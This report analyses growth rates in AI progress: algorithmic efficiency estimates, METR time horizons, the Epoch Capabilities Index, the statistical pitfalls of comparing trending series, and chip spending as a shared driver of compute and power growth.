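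The researchers used data from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on two long-established collections of text. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted well the results they had left out of the fit. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which later authors usually round to 3x.

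The paper also projects the trend across 2014 to 2023, which gives a total gain of about 22,000x, but the data shows no gain of even 10,000x. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more to effective compute than better methods did.

Newer models usually combine better methods with more computation, so their effects are hard to separate. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the first-named author, discusses this problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, and calls it potentially devastating for the estimate.

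### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Predicting text is only a small part of what people now want from language models, but most benchmarks are useful for just a year or two before the best models score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore linked 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(a × (C − D))

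where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and a model scores 50% when C equals D. Many models took several of the same tests, so the fit can compare two models that have no test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

The next step is to separate better methods from more computation. The paper assumes that

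C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, it compares models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, give an average k of 0.168. Subtracting k × ln F from each model's capability leaves b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly gain is therefore

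e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

or about 6x.

Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because the exponent is divided by k. With the same rise in b, the value of k from Llama 2 (0.20) would give 4.4x a year, and the value from Llama 3.1 (0.12) would give 12x. The paper's own estimate from Llama 3.1 is higher, at 20x, because a lower k also means that better methods account for more of the rise in capability. With the uncertainty for each generation included, the range is 1x to 50x.

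Estimating k from all models with known training compute, instead of only the 12 Llama models, reduces the estimated gain to 2.7x. That figure is probably too low, because this method attributes some of the effect of better methods to computation. A plain regression of capability on training compute and release date gives 20x. The same capability scores therefore give estimates from 2.7x to 20x, depending on the statistical method.

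### Catching up with the frontier

Measuring how efficiently developers can repeat an earlier achievement is different from measuring how far improved methods advance the best models. A company that wants to match an existing model knows that the goal is possible, may have read how others reached it, and can use the existing model to write training data. Developers at the frontier have none of these advantages, so catching up may be faster than advancing the frontier.

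Frontier progress is also harder to measure than catch-up progress, because it requires estimating how well old methods would have performed with far more computation than anyone used for them at the time. Catch-up progress can be estimated from release dates, test scores and training compute alone.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Scher measured capability with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, Scher identified the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. Scher then fitted a line to the logarithms of these models'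 training compute over time to estimate the yearly gain at that score.

The median across levels was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher considered more reliable was 57x. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40x a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and produces many more tokens, so it costs more to run. Some of the apparent saving in training came from shifting computation to inference.

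Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x. Shah then withdrew the objection. Shah still thought the method overstated catch-up progress, but agreed that 3x was too low.

Scher and Shah then made similar forecasts of the minimum training compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. Scher expected it to be 20 times less, and Shah expected about 13 times less. They disagreed mostly about how to interpret such a number.

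Catch-up progress matters most for who can build a given system. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year, warns that this progress could make rules based on training compute ineffective, because developers would eventually be able to build dangerous models with less compute than any practical threshold. Frontier progress is more relevant to whether AI research is speeding up.

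### Why the estimates disagree

The main estimates are listed below. Their ranges are not directly comparable, because some are confidence intervals, some show the spread between groups of models and others are partly personal judgements.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Most capable models, from 2023 | 6x | 1x–50x |
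| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct comparison | Catching up | 10x | 2x–400x |
| Scher, median level | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 2x–30,000x |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 57x | 2x–30,000x |
| Ho's review | Best guess for all training | 10x | 2x–50x |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later estimates also include some gains from post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. According to Ho's review, early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

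Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also make gains look bigger. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger model's capability and took 3% as much computation to train. Counting only the smaller model's training gives a gain of about 33x, but a developer without access to the larger model could not have achieved that gain. Distillation may not explain much of the disagreement, though. When Ho and colleagues (2025) included models known to be distilled, their main estimate changed only from 6x to 5x. Companies often don't disclose distillation, so the original sample may already have contained some distilled models.

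Better training data may matter more. Ho points out that a gain of 10x a year would imply a million-fold improvement over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but their designs differ too little to make that plausible. He thinks much of the improvement came from data that developers had filtered, written with other models or bought from specialist companies. None of the main estimates can separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, so part of the measured gain may come from larger budgets.

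Developers can also tune models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them more capable in general. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had used in their announcements with benchmarks they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. If tuning had added all 0.12 units over two years, removing it would lower the main estimate from 6x to about 4x a year. Tuning could therefore explain part of the gap between estimates, but probably not a tenfold difference.

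The biggest problem is the shortage of data. At each capability level, Scher's trend line is based on eight models at most. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, the yearly efficiency gain would be 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

Errors in training compute figures also push catch-up estimates upwards, because the method selects the models that seem to have used the least compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year, mainly because of mistaken figures for a couple of models. Using only the most reliable figures gives a median of 13x and a weighted average of 47x.

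Prices offer some independent evidence. Scher cites a study that found the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5x to 10x a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, the study estimated the gain from better methods at about 3x. This is a gain in inference efficiency, which may differ from the gain in training efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined an inference estimate of 3.2x with three training estimates and arrived at 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x.

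Algorithmic efficiency therefore seems likely to be growing severalfold a year, but the evidence cannot establish whether the gain is closer to 3x or 10x. The difference affects how long a training run is worthwhile. In the simple model of training length described earlier, the limit is 8.6 months at 3x a year and 4.6 months at 10x.

### Whether the gains are speeding up

The estimates rose from about 3x in 2024 to 6x and then 16x or more in 2025, but this doesn't show that progress accelerated. The later studies used different methods and included post-training, and some measured catch-up progress. Their ranges also overlap.

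A fair test of whether efficiency gains have sped up has to apply one method to different periods. Ho and colleagues (2024) did this by splitting their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Gains were faster after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a dramatic speed-up, though they had too little data to rule out a smaller one. Scher's catch-up estimates also changed little when the analysis began in July 2024 instead of March 2023. The median rose from 16x to 17x and the weighted average from 57x to 71x.

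The best evidence of acceleration comes from the combined benchmark scale. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. There is little sign that growth in training compute accelerated, so better methods could account for the change. If training compute grew 5x a year throughout, and k (the units gained per e-fold increase in compute) was 0.168, compute added 0.27 units a year. Efficiency gains would then have to rise from 1.6x a year to about 12x to account for the rest.

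This calculation is fragile. Capability growth increased 1.95x, just below the paper's 2x threshold for an acceleration. Even with that threshold, the test detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none.

Reasoning models, which use more computation for each answer, also distort the result. The faster growth began several months before they appeared, but every model in the data that set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The calculation includes only training compute, so gains from the extra computation per answer wrongly appear as gains in training efficiency. Reasoning was also a single large advance, which could raise the average rate for a year or two without speeding up later advances.

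## Comparing growth rates across the series

Doubling times across the series range from about three months, for the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, to more than four years, for the electricity that all data centres use.

### The doubling times side by side

The table below lists the main series from fastest to slowest. Epoch AI is the source for computing and power, the IEA for electricity, Coakley and colleagues for conference papers, and Ho and colleagues (2024) for algorithmic efficiency. The time horizons come from METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models.

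| Series | Window | Type | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | Since 2024 | Frontier | 89 days (2.9 months) | 109 days with older tasks |
| 50% time horizon | Since 2023 | Frontier | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107 to 161 days |
| Training compute, language models | Since 2020 | Frontier | 5.2 months | 4.6 to 6.0 months |
| 50% time horizon | Since 2019 | Frontier | 196 days (6.5 months) | 162 to 223 days with older tasks |
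| Computing capacity, largest site | Since August 2024 | Frontier | 7 months | 5 to 10 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency, predicting text | 2012–2023 | Fitted average | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Computing capacity of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | Total, flow | 9 months | 8.4 months in earlier data |
| Power capacity, largest site | Recent sites | Frontier | 10 months | 9.5 to 10.5 months |
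| Electricity, AI-focused sites | 2025 | Total, use | 21 months | 14 months for AI servers alone |
| Papers at five leading conferences | 2014–2024 | Total, flow | 3.0 years | Up to 3.4 years |
| Electricity, all data centres | 2025 | Total, use | 4.4 years | 3.8 to 4.8 years |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Since September 2024 | Frontier | None: 14 points a year | 15 points in an earlier fit |

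Some of these ranges are statistical intervals, while others only show how far two estimates differ. The gap between the fastest and slowest growth rates is still larger than any plausible error. Training compute doubles about ten times, growing more than a thousandfold, in the time electricity use at all data centres takes to double once.

The growth rates differ partly because the series are of different types. Every frontier series with a doubling time doubles within ten months, while both electricity totals take far longer.

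The series also cover different periods. The conference figures stop in 2024, and accepted papers at ICLR grew 1.45x for 2026, a rate that would double them in 22 months. The electricity figures cover a single year. By contrast, newer data are consistent with the rate for the largest site. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, up from 80,000 for the largest site in August 2024. Those two points give a doubling time of 6.3 months, close to the fitted seven.

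### Measuring the length of tasks

METR measures time horizons with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take, then runs each AI model on every task six times. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long a task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's running time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours to do the work.

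The three doubling times in METR's January 2026 table correspond to annual growth of 3.6x since 2019, 6.9x since 2023 and 17x since 2024. If growth were steady, these rates would differ only because of noise, so they suggest acceleration.

Changes in the test explain some of this. For the January table, METR expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a human eight hours or more. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with hardly any change in the models. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

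Recent models are even harder to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for a model released two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its limit was. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

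METR updates *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with new results and has warned there since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It also corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the January doubling times are slightly out of date. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving quickly but had become harder to measure.

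Time horizons may grow more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. Real tasks are often poorly specified and hard to score, whereas METR chooses tasks that a computer can score. Four months is short, but the comparison is a reason not to treat the 89-day figure as the growth rate of useful work.

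### One trend on different scales

The ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points each year, while time horizons multiply. These two descriptions can fit the same progress. In the ECI's underlying model, described earlier, a model of capability C answers a question of difficulty D correctly with probability σ(a × (C − D)). The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are then

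odds = e^(a × (C − D))

Adding a fixed amount to C therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the odds of solving one hard problem start at 1 to 4, and a year's progress multiplies them by 4.

| Year | Odds of success | Chance of success | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | Start |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Start + 14 points |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | Start + 28 points |
| 3 | 16 | 94% | Start + 42 points |

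The odds of success grow exponentially, capability rises linearly, and the chance of success levels off towards 100%. A reader could describe the same progress as explosive, steady or slowing, depending on which column they look at.

Time horizons and ECI scores can be compared directly for models that have both. The ECI scores below come from Epoch AI, and the horizons come from METR.

| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon |
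|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 5.9 times and the ECI rose 23.8 points, or about 4 points per doubling. At that rate, an ECI increase of 14 points a year corresponds to 3.5 doublings a year, or one every 104 days. This is between METR's 89 and 131 days, so the two series agree fairly well on the recent pace. But they are not independent, because they track many of the same models and both rely heavily on tests whose answers a computer can check.

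Computing power and electricity don't have this problem, because both have a natural zero. "Acceleration" in capability always refers to a chosen scale.

### Why a shared driver need not produce equal rates

Even a perfect causal link between two quantities can give them very different doubling times. Suppose that y depends on x according to

y = a × x^b

where a and b are constants. Economists call b the elasticity of y with respect to x. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln a + b × ln x, so the logarithm of y grows b times as fast as the logarithm of x, and

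doubling time of y = doubling time of x / b

If a balloon's radius doubles every 12 months, its surface area (b = 2) doubles every six months and its volume (b = 3) every four. The air going into the balloon drives all three, so different growth rates don't rule out a common driver.

If training compute drove everything else in the table, the elasticity of each series with respect to compute would be compute's doubling time divided by that series' doubling time. That would be 5.2 / 36, or 0.14, for conference papers and 0.10 for the electricity use of all data centres. For time horizons it would be 0.80, 1.20 or 1.78, depending on whether METR's trend starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. The same ratio can be calculated for any two steadily growing series, including unrelated ones, so it is not evidence of a causal link.

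Equal doubling times are no better as evidence. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. METR originally estimated that time horizons also doubled every seven months, but that estimate covers 2019 to 2025. The two rates differ over more similar periods, because time horizons have doubled every three months since 2024.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* contains a similar match. OpenAI's computing power for research and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. The paper mentions this only in a footnote, because its theory doesn't require equal rates. It assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better methods. The growth rate of the horizon is then

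e × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

where growth rates are logarithmic and e is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute.

Better methods in turn come from experiments. The paper assumes that A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the computing power used for experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures the returns to more experiments. Dividing by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If experiments and training take fixed shares of the total, the horizon grows at

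e × (1 + λ/β)

times the rate of research computing. With e = 0.5 and λ/β = 1, the multiple is exactly 1 and the lines are parallel. With λ/β = 0.5, the multiple is 0.75 and they diverge, although computing power is just as much the cause. Parallel lines are therefore an accident of the constants.

A more informative test in the paper compares models of different sizes instead of models from different years. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, developers used much the same methods and varied mainly the training compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between parameters and data raised this to 95%.

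Because models in one family come out at about the same time, a shared upward trend over the years cannot produce this result. The result supports a constant e, at least for those models. The paper does not present it as decisive, because the data cover only two families, most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the largest models show some levelling off. The result also does not show whether experiments drive better methods.

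An elasticity chosen before looking at the data would allow a stricter test. The model of Douglas and Verstyuk supplies two, 0.2 for computing resources and 0.8 for researchers. If computing resources grow 2.5x a year, like chip sales, and researchers grow 1.24x, like NeurIPS attendance, output should grow

2.5^0.2 × 1.24^0.8 = 1.43x a year

and double in just under two years. Preprint counts match this prediction, conference papers are slower at three years, and the broadest count of publications is far off at eight. The windows do not match either, so the result depends mostly on which count an analyst takes as research output.

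### Correlation between rising series

Rising series correlate strongly even when they have nothing to do with each other, so a high correlation may add little to a comparison of their growth rates, even though it uses every observation. Suppose a bakery chain's sales and the number of visitors to a museum in another country grow as follows.

| Year | Bakery sales | Growth | Museum visitors | Growth |
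|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 150 | 50% | 120 | 20% |
| 2 | 195 | 30% | 144 | 20% |
| 3 | 293 | 50% | 158 | 10% |
| 4 | 380 | 30% | 174 | 10% |

The correlation between the bakery's sales and the museum's visitors is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, but only because both series rose. Their growth rates have a correlation of exactly 0, and a good year for the bakery was as likely as not to be a good year for the museum.

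Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), Udny Yule found a correlation of 0.95 between the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Both fell between 1866 and 1911.

Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974) that series can mislead in this way even without a built-in trend. They simulated pairs of independent random walks, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. A standard significance test found a relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs, when it should have done so in only 5%. The test assumes that each observation is new information, but in a random walk most of each value carries over from the one before.

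A correlation between the logarithms of two growing series doesn't show that they are linked, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale and any two rising straight lines correlate perfectly. The closer the growth in training compute and time horizons is to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the less evidence their correlation provides of a link.

### Better tests and too little data

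One remedy is to compare changes in growth rates, as in the bakery example. If computing power drives research output, a year of unusually fast growth in computing power should tend to bring unusually fast growth in research output, in the same year or later.

Twelve annual observations give 11 growth rates. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.4, the test would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 47 years of growth rates.

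Quarterly data would help, but the chip sales data start only in 2022, which gives fewer than 20 quarters. The electricity estimates and most paper counts are annual, and the IEA's figures for AI-focused sites cover only a couple of years.

Measurement errors make growth rates harder to compare. Suppose training compute really grows 5x in a year, but the estimate for the latest model is wrong by a factor of 3. Measured growth would then be 15x or 1.7x. Errors of that size are normal in estimates of training compute and could easily hide any real variation from year to year.

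Delays also make growth rates harder to compare. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and research on new chips takes time to produce results. An analyst who does not know the length of a delay can test several, but with five independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

Removing the trend also removes some of the evidence. A driver that grew at a constant rate could cause all the growth in another series, but its growth rate would have no ups and downs to compare. A weak correlation between growth rates would not rule out that driver.

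Cointegration tests are designed to keep the long-run information. Engle and Granger (1987) set out the method in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*. Two series are cointegrated if neither keeps returning to a fixed level but some combination of them does. Similarly, a dog on a lead and its owner may both take an unpredictable path through a park, but the distance between them stays small.

To test for a link between two AI series, an analyst would regress ln y on ln x, calculate each observation's gap from the fitted line, and check whether large gaps tend to shrink. If they shrink by 30% a year, each gap is on average 0.7 times the previous one. Without a link, the ratio would be 1. An estimate from 12 annual observations would have a standard error of about 0.2, so 0.7 would be only 1.5 standard errors below 1. The test requires a difference of more than 3 standard errors, so it would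 usually miss a link that closes gaps this fast.

Computing capacity and power capacity are linked by definition, so finding cointegration between them would confirm that arithmetic relationship without identifying a cause.

### Whether the series bend together

The timing of changes in trend is the most useful evidence available. A single driver should make several series speed up or slow down together, or in a consistent order. Large changes in trend are also easier to detect than small yearly variations.

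| Date | Series | Change |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Training compute, notable models | Doubling time falls from 21 months to 6 |
| About 2017 | Electricity, all data centres | From almost flat to 12% a year |
| 2023 | Chip capacity sold | Growth surges to about 6x a year |
| 2024 | Chip capacity sold | Growth falls to about 2.5x a year |
| April to September 2024 | ECI | From 6–8 points a year to 14–15 |
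| October 2024 | 50% time horizon | Growth becomes 40% faster |
| 2025 | Electricity, all data centres | From 12% a year to 17% |

Some near-matches would occur by chance. Suppose that four unrelated series each change pace once, at a random time within the same ten years. The chance that at least two of them do so within a year of each other is

1 − 0.7^4 = 76%

The first large changes in training compute, electricity, chip sales and the ECI were spread over about 14 years. If all four had changed within the same two years, that would have been strong evidence of a common driver, because the chance of this happening is only 3%.

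The clearest mismatch between the series began around 2010, when training compute started growing much faster while data-centre electricity use stayed almost flat until 2018. AI training was then too small to affect total electricity use. AlexNet, for example, needed only two graphics chips. The mismatch therefore doesn't show whether training compute and electricity use have a shared driver now that AI accounts for a large part of the total.

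The chip surge of 2023 and the faster rise in capability from 2024 are a more promising pair. The surge came first, and a delay of a year or so would leave time to install the chips and train models on them. However, the most direct route from chips to capability is the training compute of frontier models, and its growth did not noticeably speed up in those years.

Later data also fit poorly with a simple link. Growth in chip sales fell by more than half after 2023, so growth in capability should have slowed again by 2025 or 2026. It has not. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166 in September 2026, and the straight line fitted to models up to June predicts about 165. (Epoch AI has since changed the ECI's statistical method, so newer scores may not be exactly comparable.)

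The installed stock still tripled in 2025, which weakens this objection somewhat. Developers could have used the extra chips for experiments or longer reasoning instead of larger training runs.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four capability measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, an index based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed none. For each measure, the paper fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the following six months. On the three measures that accelerated, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models.

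This is good evidence that the capability series share a driver, but not that all the series do. The driver appears to be the changes that came with reasoning models, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computation per answer. Those methods work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. WeirdML's trend may not have changed because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, although it also has just one year of data from before reasoning models.

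The exact date of the bend is less certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed it in April 2024 for the ECI and in October for time horizons. The rates of 6 and 14 points a year come from a later analysis that split the models by type instead of estimating a date, so the two groups overlap from September 2024 to February 2025.

Electricity use grew faster in 2025, after the chip surge, as expected, since new chips need power. This acceleration is weak evidence of anything more, because AI's growing share of the total raises the overall growth rate even if AI's own use grows no faster.

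There may have been another bend since October 2025. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities have since been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Data from public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Epoch AI's data show no comparable rise in the growth of chip sales over the same period, so if the bend is real, faster growth in chip supply is unlikely to be its main cause.

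## Spending as a common factor in computing and energy growth

Companies add computing capacity by buying chips, and every chip they install needs power. Spending therefore affects both computing capacity and power use, whether or not they grow at the same rate. Spending has grown about 1.7x a year across the industry and 3x to 4x a year at the leading AI developers.

### How spending enters both series

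In any period,

new computing capacity = spending on chips × price-performance

where price-performance is the computing power that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. The power those chips need is

new power demand = (new computing capacity / energy efficiency) × overhead

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on 25,000 chips at $40,000 each. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the company adds 62,500 H100-equivalents. If each chip and its share of a server draws 2 kilowatts, the hardware needs 50 megawatts, or 60 megawatts after multiplying by 1.2 for data center overhead. Spending $2 billion would double both the computing capacity and the power demand, with no change in technology.

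Growth factors multiply in these identities, so their logarithms add. If spending grows 1.7x a year, price-performance 1.49x and energy efficiency 1.4x, with constant overhead, then new power demand grows at a logarithmic rate of

ln 1.7 + ln 1.49 − ln 1.4 = 0.53 + 0.40 − 0.34 = 0.59

or 1.8x a year. Price-performance and energy efficiency almost cancel, because a dollar buys only about 6% more watts' worth of chips each year. Power demand therefore grows slightly faster than spending, while better chips make computing capacity grow much faster than either.

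Growth in computing and growth in energy use reflect the same purchases, so treating them as two independent signs of acceleration counts those purchases twice. Estimates of the two can also share data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers computing power, cost and power demand using one set of chip counts. Those chips would draw over 10 GW, excluding the overheads of servers and buildings. An error in the number of chips would change all three totals.

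OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI converted this to computing capacity using chip specifications and assumptions about which Nvidia chips OpenAI had.

| End of year | Power capacity | Estimated H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 0.7 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 0.9 |

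OpenAI's power grew 3.1x a year and its computing grew 4.1x. Computing grew faster only because of an assumed 1.34x annual improvement in chips, so the computing column is not separate evidence of how fast OpenAI expanded.

### Checking the identities against reported spending

On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI puts growth in new computing capacity at 2.5x a year and growth in price-performance at 1.49x. The growth in spending should therefore be

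2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68

or about 1.7x a year. Without the inflation adjustment, price-performance grew 1.45x and the implied growth in spending is 1.72x. The IEA expected capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) at the largest technology companies to rise 75% in 2026, which is close.

However, the three figures differ in period and scope. The capacity figure starts in 2024, the price-performance figure runs from early 2023 to the end of 2025, and the 75% is a forecast for one year. Capital spending also includes land, buildings and ordinary servers, and leaves out chips bought by other companies.

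Epoch AI lists quarterly spending on chips alongside its price-performance data, which allows a more direct check. In 2025 dollars, spending totaled $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. A line fitted to the logarithm of spending over the eight quarters from 2024 onwards gives growth of 1.7x a year, which matches the implied rate.

The match is partly luck, because two errors offset each other. First, the price-performance trend includes 2023, when price-performance barely improved. Fitted to 2024 and 2025 alone, it grew 1.8x a year, which would imply spending growth of only 1.4x. Second, the price-performance data include gains from very low-precision arithmetic, which H100-equivalents leave out. In those data, Nvidia's GB300 is 32% better value than its GB200, although the B300 and B200 chips inside them count equally as H100-equivalents. Price-performance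 measured in H100-equivalents must therefore have grown more slowly than 1.8x a year.

The same calculation works for individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 and that training costs are rising 3.5x a year, though it gives no period for the cost figure. Computation per dollar would then have improved by

5 / 3.5 = 1.43

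a year, close to the separate estimate of 1.49x for chips. If the cost estimates start from the same chip numbers and training times as the compute estimates, this is mainly a check on the bookkeeping.

The cost of the largest training run has grown 3.5x per year while total chip spending has grown 1.7x, so the run's cost as a share of that spending roughly doubles each year. Developers could sustain this because single runs started out small compared with the industry's budget, but the share cannot keep doubling.

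### How much comes from better chips

As in the breakdown of training compute, spending's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. For new capacity since 2024, that is ln 1.68 / ln 2.5, or 56%.

| Series | Total growth | Spending | Price-performance | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity, yearly rate since 2024 | 2.5x | 1.68x | 1.49x | 56% |
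| Chips sold, 2024 against 2023 | 3.8x | 3.1x | 1.23x | 85% |
| Chips sold, 2025 against 2024 | 3.1x | 1.63x | 1.91x | 43% |
| Frontier training runs, yearly rate | 5x | 3.5x | 1.43x | 78% |

The two rows for chips sold use the performance measure from the price-performance data, so their totals are higher than growth in H100-equivalents. The balance between spending and better chips can change a lot from year to year. In 2024, companies mostly bought more chips of the same generation. In 2025, they switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and better chips added more capacity than extra money did.

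Better chips are the older and usually slower component of growth in computing power. Moore's law describes a doubling every two years, or 1.41x a year. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, put the rate for AI hardware at 1.3x. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 1.49x, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. That interval excludes the earlier estimate, so the difference looks like an acceleration.

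A longer comparison makes that less certain. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. It therefore delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar, which is also growth of 1.49x a year over nine years. Price-performance improves in jumps as buyers adopt each generation. It rose at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year, so the measured growth rate depends on the period chosen.

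Prices also depend on profit margins. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whose margins are usually lower than Nvidia's. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100. If buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, average price-performance would rise even without improvements to either company's chips.

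### How fast spending has grown

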